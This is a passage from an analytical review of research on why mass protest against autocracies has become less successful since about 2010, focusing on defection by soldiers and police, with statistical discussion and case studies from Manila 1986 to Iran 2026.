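- More of them had a violent fringe. Between 30 and 35 percent did from the 1970s until 2010, and more than half did in the 2010s.

The trend in campaign size in the OMG data runs against Chenoweth's argument. Average peak size was stable until the late 1980s, fell until 2010 and then rose, so crowds were shrinking while protest worked best and growing again as it stopped working. But Chenoweth measures size as a share of the population, while OMG sorts campaigns into six brackets by number of people. A crowd of 150,000 falls in the same bracket whether the country has two million inhabitants or two hundred million. If the campaigns of the 1990s took place in smaller countries, both trends could be right. A better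 objection to Chenoweth's argument is that campaigns were also large before the 1980s, when democracy rarely followed.

Social diversity does not match the trend in success either. Campaigns drew on fewer social groups when success peaked than in the following decade. The share of campaigns with coordinated leadership, meaning direction by identifiable people or organisations such as unions, fell during the most successful years and rose after 2010. One would expect the reverse if leaderless movements were the main problem.

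These results are averages, and a feature can help individual campaigns without explaining why one decade differed from another. *The Pillars of Protest* cites a comparison of Tunisia and Egypt in 2011, in which Tunisia's protests achieved more. Tunisian trade unions kept protests going on successive days and in many places, while Egyptian activists relied on the temporary crowds that gathered after Friday prayers. Hong Kong's 2019 movement was large and mostly nonviolent, and candidates who supported it won 81 percent of the seats in local elections, but Beijing imposed a national security law the next year, and the police had arrested more than 10,000 people by May 2022.

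The comparisons are also fairly weak tests. Dahl and colleagues plotted the yearly averages for size, diversity and leadership and checked whether they moved with the effect of protest, but did not add these features to the model to see whether the curve flattened. They also did not plot the use of strikes or the presence of violent fringes, so two of Chenoweth's four explanations remain largely untested. They did find the same pattern among nonviolent campaigns alone, but that group can include campaigns with violent fringes.

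They reject social media as an explanation on different grounds. They argue that it may fit the decline after 2011 but cannot explain why protest seldom led to democracy before the 1980s, when there was no social media. They want an explanation that covers both the rise and the later fall in protest's success.

That demand is reasonable for democratisation but too strict for the removal of rulers. Protest helped to remove rulers for most of the century and stopped doing so around 2010, so one should look for a recent cause. Social media, better surveillance and governments' learning from earlier uprisings all fit that timing. The argument from the years before 1980 does not count against any of them.

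### Protest in less promising places

Dahl and colleagues tested whether success fell because people began to protest where their chances were worse, rather than because movements or governments changed. They looked first at income, since richer countries may be more ready for democracy. In the 1980s and 1990s, autocracies with campaigns were on average poorer than those without. In the 2010s they were richer than those without, and richer than campaign countries had been in any earlier decade. If wealth helps, protest should have worked better in the 2010s.

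In the 1980s, protest was most common in the Americas, Europe and the Asia-Pacific. It then increased sharply in the Middle East and North Africa in the 2000s and 2010s. The researchers reran the model, leaving out one region at a time. The decline in success remained without the Middle East and North Africa, so the failures of the Arab Spring do not fully explain it.

Neither check measures how secure the remaining rulers were. The number of autocracies fell substantially after the 1970s as countries democratised, and the first to do so were presumably the easiest to change. Those left by 2010 may have been the hardest cases in every region. The researchers controlled for how long a country had been an autocracy, and found similar trends when they allowed for lasting differences in how likely each country was to democratise. These adjustments would not reveal whether the remaining autocracies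 were, on average, harder for protesters to move than earlier ones.

### More repression, or cleverer repression

Governments may also have become more repressive. Dahl and colleagues compared autocracies with and without campaigns on two V-Dem measures, one for physical violence by the state and one for official control over which civic organisations may exist. Both run from 0 (least repressive) to 1 (most repressive).

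| Decade | Violence: with campaigns | Violence: without | Civic control: with campaigns | Civic control: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 1960s | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 1970s | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 1980s | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 1990s | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 2000s | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| 2010s | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

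Physical violence does not explain the decline. In countries with campaigns, it was about as common in the 2010s as in the 2000s and less common than in the 1990s, when protest was most effective.

The researchers also dismiss civic control as a cause, because its level in the 2010s was still substantially below that of protest's best years. Their figures support this only for the 1980s. In the 1990s, when protest's effect was near its peak, the score was 0.48, slightly lower than the 0.51 of the 2010s. Over the whole period, changes in control match changes in protest's success better than the researchers allow. Control was tight from the 1950s to the 1970s, when protest rarely led to democracy, loosened as protest began to work, and tightened a little as it stopped working. That tightening was small and left control looser than in the 1980s, when protest did work, so it can hardly be the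 main cause of the decline, but it is too early to rule it out.

Both scores describe a country as a whole, not what its government did to a particular campaign. They are also poor measures of the kind of repression many scholars have in mind. Chenoweth argues that governments have learned to infiltrate movements, divide them, and provoke them into violence before the movements have broad support. In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) argue that autocrats have modernised repression while movements have reduced nonviolent struggle to street protest. Review of Democracy's interview with them, *Outpaced by Autocrats?* (2026), lists some of the newer methods: tax investigations, foreign-agent laws, surveillance, using proxies to attack opponents, and buying loyalty.

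A government that ruins an opposition newspaper with a tax audit may score no worse for violence than one that leaves the paper alone. If such methods work well enough, the government needs less violence and its score improves. The figures are therefore evidence against the idea that more repression explains the falling success of protest, but they are little help in judging whether cleverer repression does. Maksimovic and Raqib have no comparable test of their own argument. Both work for organisations that promote nonviolent action, so they have some reason to prefer an explanation in which the method is sound and protesters need to adapt.

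They also argue that judging success by whether a leader falls within a single round of protest misses real gains. The check with smaller democratic improvements partly addresses this objection, since the decline appeared there too. But a two-year window still misses the contribution of an uprising that fails but prepares the ground for another one five years later.

### Loyal elites, better monitoring and foreign patrons

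Rudolfsen and Dahl write that they do not know for certain why protest became less effective. They favour explanations based on what a ruler's allies stand to gain or lose, and on how foreign governments affect those gains and losses.

Senior politicians and officers have more reason to abandon a ruler if they can expect a decent future afterwards, as many could around 1990. In Albania the communist leader Ramiz Alia called elections in 1991 as dissent grew, and his party won a majority against a weak opposition. Aleksander Kwaśniewski, a former communist official, became president of Poland in 1995. V-Dem summarises research by Djuve and Knutsen (2025), which found that mass protest often changes regimes indirectly, by altering the incentives of people inside them.

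In more recent cases, elites have either stayed loyal or abandoned the ruler without accepting democracy. Bahrain's ruling coalition did not split in 2011. In Venezuela, some high-level figures defected, but the military stayed loyal and the government survived. Egypt's elites dropped Mubarak but excluded leading candidates from later elections. In Sudan, the army dissolved the transitional council in 2021. A ruler's allies may also have learned that they can promise elections, wait for the crowds to go home and break the promise.

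Better monitoring could help a ruler keep these allies together. A ruler who can see which minister is talking to the opposition can reward or remove him before others follow. Thaler (2026) writes in *Protest and Change in an Undemocratic Moment* that governments have a greater capacity for surveillance and repression than at almost any other time in history. But Dahl and colleagues offer better monitoring only as a plausible explanation and have not tested it, since their study includes no measure of monitoring, whether of the elite or anyone else.

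Changes in foreign support for autocrats fit both the rise and the fall in the success of mass protest. During much of the Cold War, the United States supported friendly autocrats because it feared what elections might bring. That fear receded in the 1980s, and American pressure on Marcos to hold early elections in the Philippines helped create the conditions for his fall. In the 1980s and 1990s, Western lenders sometimes made political reform a condition of their loans, which led countries such as Kenya to allow competitive elections. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States again gave priority to stability, especially in the Middle East, and it did not impose sanctions on Egypt or suspend aid after the coup of 2013. By then China had become an alternative source of money and diplomatic support.

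Chenoweth doubts that foreign patrons matter this much, arguing that campaigns have depended more on mass participation and defection than on foreign governments, and that the United States never consistently championed democracy. It helped install the Shah in Iran, Mobutu in Congo and Pinochet in Chile. But all three came to power before the 1980s, when protest had no detectable effect on democratisation, which is what one would expect if foreign backing matters. The case for foreign backing is weaker when it concerns Donald Trump's election in 2016, because protest's effect was no longer statistically significant by then.

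Foreign backing and participation may both matter. Officers who learn that a patron will no longer protect their ruler have a new reason to defect. Still, the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the curve, and several things rose and fell between 1980 and 2014. They call their examples suggestive and say a proper test would need new data.

### After 2019

The data end before several large uprisings. In Madagascar, protests drove President Andry Rajoelina out of the country in October 2025. They were part of a recent wave of youth protest that Chenoweth and Cebul discuss in *Why Gen-Z Is Rising*. In Serbia, a student movement won a parliamentary majority in November 2026, through an election rather than by forcing anyone from office. A few such victories would not return the success rate to its peak, but changing only about 10 outcomes was enough to soften the decline, and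 nobody has yet run the model on the years since 2019.

The more serious gap is that the model has no variable for whether soldiers and police obeyed, even though the explanation Dahl and colleagues find most promising is that a ruler's allies now have less reason to break away. The researchers considered the most detailed data on defection by security forces but found them of little use for recent years, because the data end in 2013, just before the effect of protest on democratisation stops being detectable.

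## Cross-national data on defection by soldiers and police

The best-known estimate, from Stephan and Chenoweth, is that defection makes a nonviolent campaign forty-six times more likely to succeed. Their yes-or-no measure of defection counts only large-scale breakdowns in obedience, at any point up to the end of the campaign. By this measure, security forces defected in 52 percent of successful nonviolent campaigns and 32 percent of successful violent ones.

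### What "forty-six times" means

The exact figure is 46.51. It comes from a model of 94 nonviolent campaigns with three possible outcomes: success, limited success and failure. It is a ratio of two ratios:

46.51 = [P(success) / P(failure), with defection] ÷ [P(success) / P(failure), without defection]

P stands for probability, so each bracket gives the odds of success against failure. The model holds some other factors fixed, including repression, foreign support, the level of democracy and the length of the campaign.

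Multiplying the odds of success by 46.5 is not the same as multiplying the probability by 46.5. A campaign with a 50 percent chance of success has odds of 1 to 1. Defection would raise the odds to 46.5 to 1, a 98 percent chance, which is almost double the original. A probability above about 2 percent cannot rise 46.5-fold, because it would exceed 100 percent. The table converts the odds ratio into probabilities for three starting points, leaving out limited successes.

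| Chance of success without defection | With defection: nonviolent campaigns (ratio 46.5) | With defection: all campaigns that met a violent crackdown (ratio 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 19% |
| 20% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 98% | 82% |

The last column uses a separate model of 234 violent and nonviolent campaigns. Among violent campaigns alone, the ratio was 2.1, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Defection also made no detectable difference to a nonviolent campaign's chance of a limited success. If defection mainly pushed governments to bargain, it would probably have raised that chance, though with 94 campaigns spread over three outcomes the model could easily miss a moderate effect.

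A ratio as large as 46 also depends on very few campaigns. If soldiers defected in 25 of 50 successful campaigns and 1 of 50 failed ones, the odds of success would be 25 to 1 with defection and 25 to 49 without it, a ratio of 49. If soldiers had defected in one more of the failed campaigns, the ratio would be 24.

The real data are probably close to this example. Soldiers defected in 52 percent of successes, so a ratio of 46.5 implies that they defected in only about 2 percent of failures, unless the model's other factors greatly affect the ratio. In a sample this small, 2 percent of failures is about one campaign. The precise multiple is therefore unreliable, but one can trust the finding that defection was common in nonviolent campaigns that won and very rare in those that failed.

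Stephan and Chenoweth had also expected nonviolent campaigns to cause more defection than violent ones. In their model of 267 campaigns, the odds of defection were about 1.5 times as high in nonviolent campaigns, but the 95 percent range ran from roughly 0.9 to 2.6, so the data were compatible with either no difference or a large one.

### Different campaigns, different disloyalty

Part of the trouble may be that a single data column combines acts with different causes. *Security force disloyalty in nonviolent and violent campaigns, 1970–2013* (Dahl, Rivera Celestino and colleagues, 2026) introduced a dataset devoted to the subject. In *Disaggregating Defection*, Dahl and colleagues separate the forms of disloyalty and argue that each depends on what a soldier would lose by repressing, fighting or leaving.

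For a soldier who faces an unarmed crowd, the main burden is having to repress it, and he can avoid that by standing still, without leaving his unit. A soldier in a civil war may die however half-heartedly he fights, so he has a stronger reason to get away. He may also have somewhere to go, because armed rebels can take him into their ranks, while an unarmed movement has no army for him to join.

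The results fit this reasoning. Nonviolent campaigns make three forms of disloyalty more likely: shirking, public criticism of the government or support for the campaign, and withdrawal of support from the government. Desertion and side-switching are more likely in violent campaigns. Nonviolent campaigns are also more likely to set off large-scale shifts in loyalty, but when disloyalty of any size is counted, the results show no effect of the campaign's method.

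This helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed. If a single measure of defection combines shirking, which nonviolence encourages, with desertion, which war encourages, the two differences can cancel out. This explanation accounts less fully for the result of Stephan and Chenoweth, who counted only large-scale breakdowns and still found no clear difference. But their range of estimates was wide enough to include a real difference, and their data went back to 1900.

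Shirking, one of the forms of defection that nonviolent campaigns encourage, is the hardest to observe. The later, year-by-year version of NAVCO mainly records soldiers and police who publicly announce their support for a campaign, although it also counts police who refuse to act on orders. Its coders could easily miss a unit that quietly fails to turn up. The dataset also uses a single column for the army and the police. The coders entered "yes" for Egypt and Tunisia in 2011, where the army sided with the protesters but there is no significant evidence that the police did.

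Dahl and colleagues explain which campaigns produce which forms of disloyalty. They do not compare how much each form helps a campaign win, so nobody yet knows whether a thousand soldiers who stand idle help protesters more than a hundred who change sides. *Standing Idly by during the Revolution* (Gates, Dahl and Nygård 2016), an earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers, counts desertion and shirking alike as defection and reports that defection substantially raises a nonviolent campaign's chances of success.

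### Defection comes early or seldom

Gates and colleagues also found that violent uprisings last about two and a half times as long as nonviolent ones on average. A nonviolent campaign can end quickly either because the government represses it brutally or because large parts of the security forces defect.

Defection becomes less likely as a campaign goes on. *A long walk to freedom?* (Williamson 2018) used yearly NAVCO data on 250 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1945 to 2006. Security forces defected in 47 percent of the nonviolent campaigns. But among campaigns that lasted longer than a year and had no defection in the first year, only 22 percent had one later.

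Williamson attributes this to what soldiers learn about one another. A soldier who defects alone risks his job and perhaps his life, so he wants to know whether others will follow, which is hard to tell at the start of an uprising. Each time his unit obeys orders against a crowd, he becomes more confident that it will obey the next time, and the government looks safer. Crowds also tend to shrink as protesters lose hope, which gives him another reason to stay loyal.

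The figures do not prove that time itself has this effect, because armies differ in loyalty from the outset and the least loyal tend to defect in the first year. Campaigns that have seen no defection by the end of that year therefore disproportionately face loyal armies. The share with later defection would be low even if soldiers learned nothing from their comrades' behaviour.

Foreign governments may also affect what officers expect. Among nonviolent campaigns from 1970 to 2009, substantial Western support for the protesters was associated with more defection in armies that had ties to the American military through training programmes. Defection was most likely when the United States and at least one other Western power backed the campaign. Officers who trained in the United States presumably have contacts there, and more to lose if the American government turns against their own. But only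 31 of 356 cases had such joint backing, and Western governments may prefer to back campaigns that already look likely to win.

Stephan and Chenoweth found that foreign state support did not help nonviolent campaigns succeed. The two results are compatible because Stephan and Chenoweth's model held the level of defection fixed, so it would miss any effect that foreign support has by persuading officers to defect.

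### Cause or symptom

Defection may result from a campaign's success instead of causing it. In *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, Dworschak (2020) bases his account on the idea that the risk of defection surges when troops see that they are on the losing side. Williamson likewise expects soldiers to stay loyal if they think the government will survive. Dworschak applies the idea to how governments divide their forces, while Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found defection more likely where rulers had used many kinds of coup-proofing.

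The invented campaigns above show how far this could distort the estimate. Suppose that 50 of the governments were doomed before the first protest, the other 50 were secure, and soldiers only tried to guess the winner. Half of the doomed governments lost their troops before the end, and one secure government lost some of its troops because they guessed wrong. The ratio is again 49, although defection changed none of the outcomes.

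Stephan and Chenoweth acknowledge that their design cannot establish causation, because it ignores the order of events. An army that refused its first order to shoot and an army that changed sides as the president fled the country are both coded "yes" for defection.

Hindsight may add to the problem. Coders depend largely on what journalists and historians have written. A successful revolution attracts books in which officers who wavered explain themselves, but after a failed one such officers have good reason to keep quiet. The coding rules for the newer NAVCO data let coders record no defection when they find no evidence of it, if the campaign is otherwise well documented, so officers who kept quiet about defecting can be counted as loyal. Where documentation is poor, coders may leave the entry blank. Of the 928 campaign-years from 1981 to 2006 that Dworschak studied, 336 had no entry for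 defection. Coders had recorded defection in 22 percent of the rest.

Coders may also disagree about whether a campaign or the army brought down a ruler. Gleditsch, Olar and Radean, in *Going, going, gone?*, discuss Algeria in 2019, where mass protests continued until the military called for President Abdelaziz Bouteflika to be declared unfit to rule. He resigned the next day. The army forced his resignation, but it probably would not have acted without the protests. Gleditsch and colleagues compare such disagreements to the difficulty doctors have in agreeing on a patient's underlying cause of death. To avoid the judgement, they record only whether a leader left office while people were protesting. This is easier to code but does not show what the soldiers contributed.

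Still, defection is unlikely to be only a by-product of victory. Holmberg (2023), in *The decline in success of nonviolent conflicts*, analysed yearly data on nonviolent campaigns. The reported percentages imply about 62 campaign-years with defection and 50 with a victory between 1945 and 1999. At least a dozen of the years with defection therefore brought no victory, so soldiers did not defect only when the outcome was settled, and coders did not record defection only for campaigns that won.

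Defection can also be both a symptom of a ruler's weakness and a cause of his fall in the same uprising. The first soldiers to defect may do so because he looks weak, but he might have survived if they had stayed loyal.

Better data could help show whether defection helps campaigns succeed or whether soldiers defect because a campaign is already winning. Yearly records are too coarse, because many nonviolent campaigns end within a year. With daily records, researchers could check whether soldiers usually refused orders before or after ministers resigned and the ruler began to negotiate his exit. Early refusal would count against the idea that soldiers merely follow events, though they might still have foreseen the outcome. Coders could reduce hindsight bias by using only reports that journalists filed before anyone knew who would win.

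The most convincing evidence would come from differences in obedience unrelated to the ruler's strength. Suppose an army's rota, fixed months before an uprising, happened to place locally recruited units in one city and outsiders in another. If the local units refused orders more often and the protesters there achieved more, the ruler's general weakness could not explain the difference, since both cities had the same ruler. None of the cross-national studies above makes such a comparison.

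### Victories without defection

About 48 percent of the successful nonviolent campaigns in the original data had no large-scale defection. Stephan and Chenoweth point to many of the European revolutions of 1989, in which civilians and officials may have shifted their loyalty but the security forces did not. In the later data, Holmberg's figures for 2000 to 2013 include about 37 victorious campaign-years but only 23 with defection, so at least a dozen victories also came in campaign-years with no recorded defection.

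Some of these campaigns may have benefited from disobedience that coders could not see, or from a ruler's fear of it. Counting every such case would make the claim that campaigns need defection almost impossible to disprove, because one could say that any ruler who gave way without a massacre had doubted his troops. On the measures researchers have used, defection greatly raises the success rate of nonviolent campaigns, but they can win without it.

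### Has defection become rarer?

Holmberg, then a graduate student at Uppsala University, compared nonviolent campaigns before and after 2000 and found that recorded defection had fallen by almost half.

| Share of nonviolent campaign-years with: | 1945–1999 | 2000–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Defection by security forces | 24.9% | 13.5% |
| Defection by senior civilian officials | 26.4% | 22.2% |
| Victory | 19.5% | 21.6% |

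The 11-point fall in defection by security forces is probably too large to be chance. Its margin of error would be about 7 points if every campaign-year were independent, but years from the same campaign resemble one another, so the true margin is wider. The share of years with a victory did not fall in this table, because newer campaigns were shorter. A campaign that wins in its first year adds one victorious year out of one, while a campaign that wins in its fifth adds one out of five. The drop in defection is more striking because soldiers tend to defect early, so shorter campaigns should also have raised the share of years with defection.

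The drop may partly reflect which campaigns the compilers found. They may have missed more obscure failures from the earlier decades, which would make the older campaigns on the list unusually successful and unusually likely to include defections. Officers may also have become more discreet. According to Gleditsch and colleagues, irregular removals made up about a third of all leaders' exits in the 1970s but less than a tenth after the 1990s, and would-be coup-makers now have reason to press a leader to resign voluntarily. A general who privately demands a resignation has withdrawn his obedience, but someone coding the data may see only that the leader resigned.

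If the fall in success is real, smaller crowds could have contributed to it. The average number of participants in Holmberg's data fell from about 580,000 to 155,000, and the campaigns drew on a narrower range of social groups. Violence by protesters is a less likely explanation, because the share of campaign-years in which a movement either had no violent fringe or clearly opposed the one it had rose from 79 to 86 percent.

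Holmberg also concludes that defection has come to matter less. Before 2000, it multiplied the odds of victory in a given year by 10.5, which would raise a 10 percent chance to 54 percent. After 2000, the estimate was 3.3 and no longer statistically significant. But the later model covers only 84 campaign-years, and its estimates are so unstable that repression that backfired on the government appears to multiply the odds of victory by more than 10,000. For defection, the reported statistics imply a 95 percent range of about 2 to 48 before 2000 and 0.1 to 94 afterwards. The second range contains the whole of the first, so defection may matter less than it did, just as much, or more.

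Rarer defection could explain a substantial part of the decline in nonviolent campaigns' success, but probably not all of it. This rough estimate assumes that the earlier link between defection and victory was entirely causal, and that a campaign had a 10 percent chance of victory in a year without defection and a 54 percent chance in a year with it. A drop in defection from 24.9 to 13.5 percent of years would then lower the average yearly chance of victory from 21 to 16 percent, or by about a quarter. The success rate per campaign roughly halved between the 1990s and the 2010s, though the comparison is loose because one rate is per year and the other per campaign. Defection would explain less of the decline if soldiers often defect because the ruler is already losing.

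No study has shown that nonviolent campaigns fail more often because soldiers defect less often. Holmberg comes closest by comparing the two trends, but does not test how much the trend in defection explains the trend in success. Chenoweth and Shay's yearly NAVCO data and the PRIO data on forms of disloyalty both end in 2013, so they miss most of the 2010s, when campaigns succeeded far less often than in the 1990s.

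Researchers could extend the comparison with existing datasets. Major Episodes of Contention, which also records defection, runs to 2018. *Introducing the Military Mutinies and Defections Database (MMDD), 1945–2017* (Johnson 2021) lists all kinds of military indiscipline, whether or not anyone was protesting at the time. To use that list, researchers would have to match each event to a campaign and discard the mutinies in which soldiers were only demanding their pay.

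## Case studies and surveys of soldiers ordered against crowds

Yearly data rarely show whether an army refused to shoot before or after its ruler had effectively lost power. Histories of single uprisings sometimes do, because historians can trace an order from the ruler to the soldiers facing the crowd. But historians mostly write about uprisings with dramatic endings, so a handful of cases can illustrate how soldiers come to refuse but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

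### What a soldier has to guess

A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd has to judge who is in it, what his comrades will do, what punishment he risks and who will soon be in power.

Governments try to shape how soldiers and police see a crowd before they face it. Nennstiel notes that superiors may tell security forces that foreign agents or a narrow interest group are behind a protest, or that the protesters plan violence. Protesters try to correct this impression. Czechoslovaks argued with the invading soldiers in 1968, and Serbian activists in 1999 and 2000 used their arrests to talk to policemen in the cells. In Belarus in 2020 and Myanmar in 2021, opponents of the government sent encrypted messages to the lower and middle ranks.

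Soldiers ordered to shoot protesters may face a court martial if they refuse, or a trial if they obey and the government falls. Officers who have already killed protesters have the most to fear from a new government, so some movements have promised not to prosecute past abuses. Others have promised to protect soldiers' careers. Nennstiel warns that such promises can divide the movement.

A soldier's decision to fire on a crowd can depend more on what he expects his comrades to do than on his opinion of the ruler. *Military Repression and Restraint in Algeria* (Grewal 2023) draws on earlier work that treats this decision as a coordination game, in which each person does best by doing what the others do. A soldier who refuses alone is easy to punish, but if the rest of his unit refuses and he fires, he takes all the blame. Soldiers who dislike their ruler may obey for years because each expects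 the others to obey. A public event, such as a colonel's radio announcement, can then change the behaviour of many units within hours without changing anyone's opinion of the ruler.

### Generals, officers and conscripts

These guesses differ by rank. Albrecht and Ohl (2016), in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty*, give soldiers three options when a ruler orders them to suppress unrest:

- Exit: they stay in barracks, hold their fire when deployed, or leave the country.
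- Resistance: they fight for the challengers or stage a coup.
- Loyalty: they use force to defend the ruler.

Exit covers shirking and most desertion. Resistance combines side-switching with coups, which most research on defection keeps apart.

Albrecht and Ohl interviewed more than a hundred soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. As The Washington Post's *Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders* summarises their argument, a ruler first turns to his top commanders, who usually obey early in an uprising because they have a secure place in the elite and revolt is risky. The commanders pass the order to men with poor career prospects, who have to do the shooting. These men have less reason to be loyal but also less freedom to act on their preferences, so they tend to obey as long as their commanders can watch and punish them.

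In Yemen in 2011, the senior general Ali Mohsen stayed loyal at first, then joined the opposition as the protests continued and the president's son looked likely to inherit power. Mohsen's division followed him because he paid its salaries directly. In Syria the generals stayed with Assad, and overlapping intelligence services at first kept the lower ranks obedient. As that supervision weakened, many conscripts and junior officers left. Yemen's armed forces lost entire units and nearly dissolved, while Syria's army lost men but kept its structure, a difference that a count of defectors would not show.

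### Manila, February 1986

In the Philippines too, the first defections came from the top. President Marcos had claimed victory in an early election on 7 February 1986 that many observers considered fraudulent. On Saturday 22 February, Enrile and Ramos, fearing arrest over the coup plot, shut themselves in two military camps in Manila with a few hundred men. A determined attack that night would probably have ended the revolt, but Marcos held back. That evening Cardinal Jaime Sin, the archbishop of Manila, appealed on Catholic radio for people to go and protect the rebels.

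By Sunday afternoon a huge crowd filled the avenue between the camps. A column of marines with armoured vehicles drove towards it, met praying nuns and families who would not move, and eventually turned back. On Monday morning, a helicopter unit that Marcos's commanders had counted on landed inside one of the camps and joined the rebels. A marine colonel with guns in range of the same camp was repeatedly ordered to fire and kept answering that he was still positioning them. Marcos left the presidential palace in American helicopters on Tuesday evening, after an ally of President Ronald Reagan advised him to go.

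In Albrecht and Ohl's terms, the minister, the general and the pilots resisted, while the colonel chose exit without leaving his post. Marcos still commanded most of the army on Saturday night, so these soldiers were not simply abandoning a beaten man. Each refusal made the next one safer. Enrile and Ramos refused first, to save themselves and not because of the crowd, but the crowd made an attack on them much harder to order and carry out.

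### Beijing, May and June 1989

Early refusals in Beijing did not stop the crackdown. The Chinese government declared martial law on 20 May 1989, after weeks of student-led protest in Tiananmen Square. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the elite 38th Army, had refused to lead his troops into the city. His superiors removed him, and a court martial later sentenced him to five years in prison. Seven retired senior officers signed a letter against bringing in the army. Residents blocked the first convoys, fed the soldiers and argued with them, and within days the troops pulled back.

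Deng Xiaoping, China's most powerful leader, and his allies then had almost two weeks to prepare a second attempt. They brought in units from several parts of the country, perhaps 200,000 soldiers in all. Political officers gave the troops the party's account of the protests and limited their access to other news. On the night of 3 June the army advanced with live ammunition and killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. The 38th Army, under a new commander, took part in some of the worst shooting.

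Grewal, citing earlier research, writes that soldiers first showed restraint because the protesters were nonviolent and friendly towards them, and that the protesters' turn to violence then led to the massacre. This gives too much weight to the protesters' conduct. The leadership had imposed martial law and gathered the troops while the protest was still overwhelmingly peaceful, and much of the violence against soldiers came during the assault.

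Unlike in Manila, the leadership had the power and the time to replace the men who refused. Xu had also refused in private. Few soldiers in other units probably knew in time that a general had refused, so his refusal gave them little reason to expect others to do the same.

### Cairo and Manama, 2011

Egypt's uprising began on 25 January 2011. Three days later crowds overwhelmed the police, who withdrew from the streets, and President Mubarak sent in the army. Protesters hugged and kissed the soldiers and chanted that the army and the people were "one hand". On 31 January the army promised not to use force against them. But on 2 February soldiers mostly stood by while Mubarak's supporters, some on horses and camels, attacked the crowd in Tahrir Square. The top generals met without Mubarak on 10 February, and the next day he resigned and handed them power.

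For most of those eighteen days the army chose exit rather than resistance. Its generals had reason to keep Mubarak because they had large budgets and political influence to protect. Grewal argues that the benefits in such armies go mostly to the top, so generals may abandon a ruler because they doubt that the lower ranks would obey an order to shoot. The United States, which armed and trained the Egyptian army, also pressed it not to repress the protests.

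In Bahrain the protests began on 14 February. Before dawn on 17 February, police cleared the protesters' camp at the Pearl Roundabout in Manama, the capital, and killed four people. Soldiers fired on marchers the next day. The government then withdrew the troops and the protesters returned. In mid-March about a thousand Saudi soldiers and several hundred police from the United Arab Emirates arrived, the king declared a state of emergency, and his forces cleared the roundabout again. Virtually all of the soldiers obeyed orders.

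Researchers disagree about why Bahrain's army obeyed. Grewal emphasises sect, since a mostly Sunni army with many members from abroad faced a mostly Shia crowd. Albrecht and Ohl accept that sect may have shaped soldiers' attitudes, but give more weight to the chain of command. Bahrain's commanders stood to lose their positions under reform, and in such a small country they could easily monitor and punish their men. Both explanations predict obedience in Bahrain, so that case cannot settle the dispute. In Syria, Sunni conscripts at first mostly obeyed orders to repress other Sunnis and left in large numbers only as supervision weakened, which supports Albrecht and Ohl's explanation. But the officers who stayed to the end came disproportionately from Assad's own Alawi minority, as Grewal's explanation would predict.

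### Nepal, Madagascar and Iran, 2025–26

In Nepal, an elected government fell within two days even though its police obeyed orders. On 8 September 2025, young people marched in Kathmandu against corruption and a ban on social media. Police opened fire, and at least 19 people died across the country that day. Chenoweth and Cebul describe a peaceful march that violent rioters quickly overtook. The next day, crowds burned down the parliament building and the homes of prominent politicians, dozens more died, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

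The Nepali army flew ministers to safety but took control of the streets only that night, after Oli had gone. Activists chose an interim leader on Discord, a chat platform, and the former chief justice Sushila Karki took office on 12 September, with elections set for March 2026. The army's delay was a form of shirking if Oli wanted troops to save his government, but it was not defection if he never gave such an order.

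In Madagascar, the defection of one army unit, Capsat, decided the outcome of protests against water and power cuts. The protests began on 25 September 2025 and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. On 11 October, Capsat soldiers urged other forces to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters in the capital. The next day, according to Afriquinfos' *Un an jour pour jour sans Andry Rajoelina* (2026), a unit declared that it had taken control of the army. President Rajoelina left on a French military aircraft, and the military replaced him with Capsat's commander, Colonel Michael Randrianirina.

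Graffiti in Madagascar's capital still reads "Thank you, Capsat", according to AFP's *A year after military power grab, Madagascar awaits change*. But in allAfrica's *Madagascar* (2026), a prominent activist complains that the protesters' basic demands "still haven't been met". The new rulers had promised elections within two years. In November 2026, a promised national consultation had barely begun, allAfrica reported. By then, according to The Rio Times' *Madagascar May Hold Only One Vote in 2027* (2026), the government was treating a constitutional referendum as its main vote of 2027, and a presidential election that year looked harder to hold.

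Iran's rulers had enough people willing to shoot protesters. Protests over the collapse of the currency began in late December 2025 and spread across the country. Security forces killed thousands of protesters on 8 and 9 January 2026, Ilves (2026) recalls in *After Six Months*, on the Arabic news site Alhurra. In *Six Months After Iran's January 2026 Protests, Questions Over the Death Toll*, written for a site sympathetic to the opposition, Novak (2026) stresses that the exact number is still uncertain. A United Nations mission found that the security forces had killed people on a "shocking" scale in all 31 provinces, according to Radio Farda's *UN Fact-Finding Committee*. In September the mission called the crackdown a crime against humanity, The National reported in *Iran protest crackdown amounted to crimes against humanity, UN mission says* (2026).

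Killing on that scale, in every province, required obedience from far more than a few picked units in Tehran. Some members of the forces may have refused, but not enough to stop it. The official account, in which "martyr" soldiers fought foreign-backed terrorist cells, is also the kind of story that makes an order to shoot easier to obey.

### Asking Algerian soldiers during an uprising

Surveys can record what soldiers think before anyone knows how an uprising will end. The largest such survey comes from Algeria, where weekly protests against President Bouteflika began on 22 February 2019. After the army forced him out on 2 April, the protests continued for another year, increasingly against the generals. The police arrested hundreds of people, but neither soldiers nor police fired on the crowds.

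Grewal recruited Algerian soldiers through Facebook advertisements between April 2019 and February 2020, because an interviewer who approached them in person would have risked arrest. Almost 4,000 of the 18,744 people who completed the questionnaire reported military experience. Grewal removed those who gave inconsistent answers or did not know that a sergeant outranks a corporal, which left 2,235. About a third were on active duty, and the rest had left the forces.

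Grewal asked respondents to imagine that military personnel had been ordered to repress the protesters, then asked, "Do you think the military would agree or refuse to repress the protesters?" Of the respondents, 73.5 percent expected the military to refuse, 10.5 percent expected it to obey and 16 percent were neutral. Grewal asked about "the military" rather than the respondents themselves, partly so that they would not have to admit to disloyalty and partly because soldiers act on what they expect of one another. On another question, 71 percent agreed that soldiers would not fire on their countrymen even if officers wanted to preserve the system.

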